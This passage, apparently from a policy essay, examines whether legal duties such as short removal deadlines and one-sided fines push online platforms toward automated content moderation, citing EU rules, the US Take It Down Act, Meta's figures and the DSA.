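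EFF's rule is the hardest of these to defend in general. If a model were clearly better than people at a task in every language, following the rule would mean keeping the worse system. The Santa Clara condition handles this case better because it depends on measured quality. But EFF's rule has a practical advantage, because a company that keeps its reviewers still has people to turn to when the model fails.

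### Whether legal duties push platforms towards automation

EFF's seventh recommendation is based on an old objection to platform regulation, that if the law punishes companies for leaving illegal posts up, they will install more software and remove too much. The threshold formula supports this objection, because a fine for missed violations lowers the company's best threshold for removal even though the harm to users is unchanged.

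Short legal deadlines add to the pressure on platforms to automate moderation. An EU regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives them 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A large platform can hardly search for those copies without matching software.

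Meta says that laws in a limited number of countries require it to restrict content automatically and at scale. It restricted content under local law over 27 million times in the second half of 2025, down from over 35 million in the first half, and attributes the fall to fewer automated blocks in Indonesia. These totals don't show how many of the blocked posts were illegal.

The law doesn't explain most automated moderation, which companies would have adopted anyway because of size and cost. Nearly all moderation decisions in the EU enforce a platform's own terms. YouTube turned to removing content without human review in 2020 because its reviewers went home, and Meta is now adopting language models for moderation in the United States, where the law requires far less.

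Legal rules can also slow automation or make companies use it more carefully. Under the EU's terrorism regulation, authorities may not oblige a company to use automated tools. The DSA requires large platforms to treat wrongful removals as a risk, and the Brazilian court ordered human review of automatic restrictions. Such duties give a company more reason to avoid wrongful removals, which raises its best threshold again.

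So the objection is strong against laws that combine short deadlines with fines only for missed violations, and much weaker against duties to measure and reduce both missed violations and wrongful removals. Whether the DSA belongs in the second group depends on enforcement. If regulators fine a company for illegal posts that stay up but never for lawful posts that its software takes down, the company will still fear misses more than wrongful removals.
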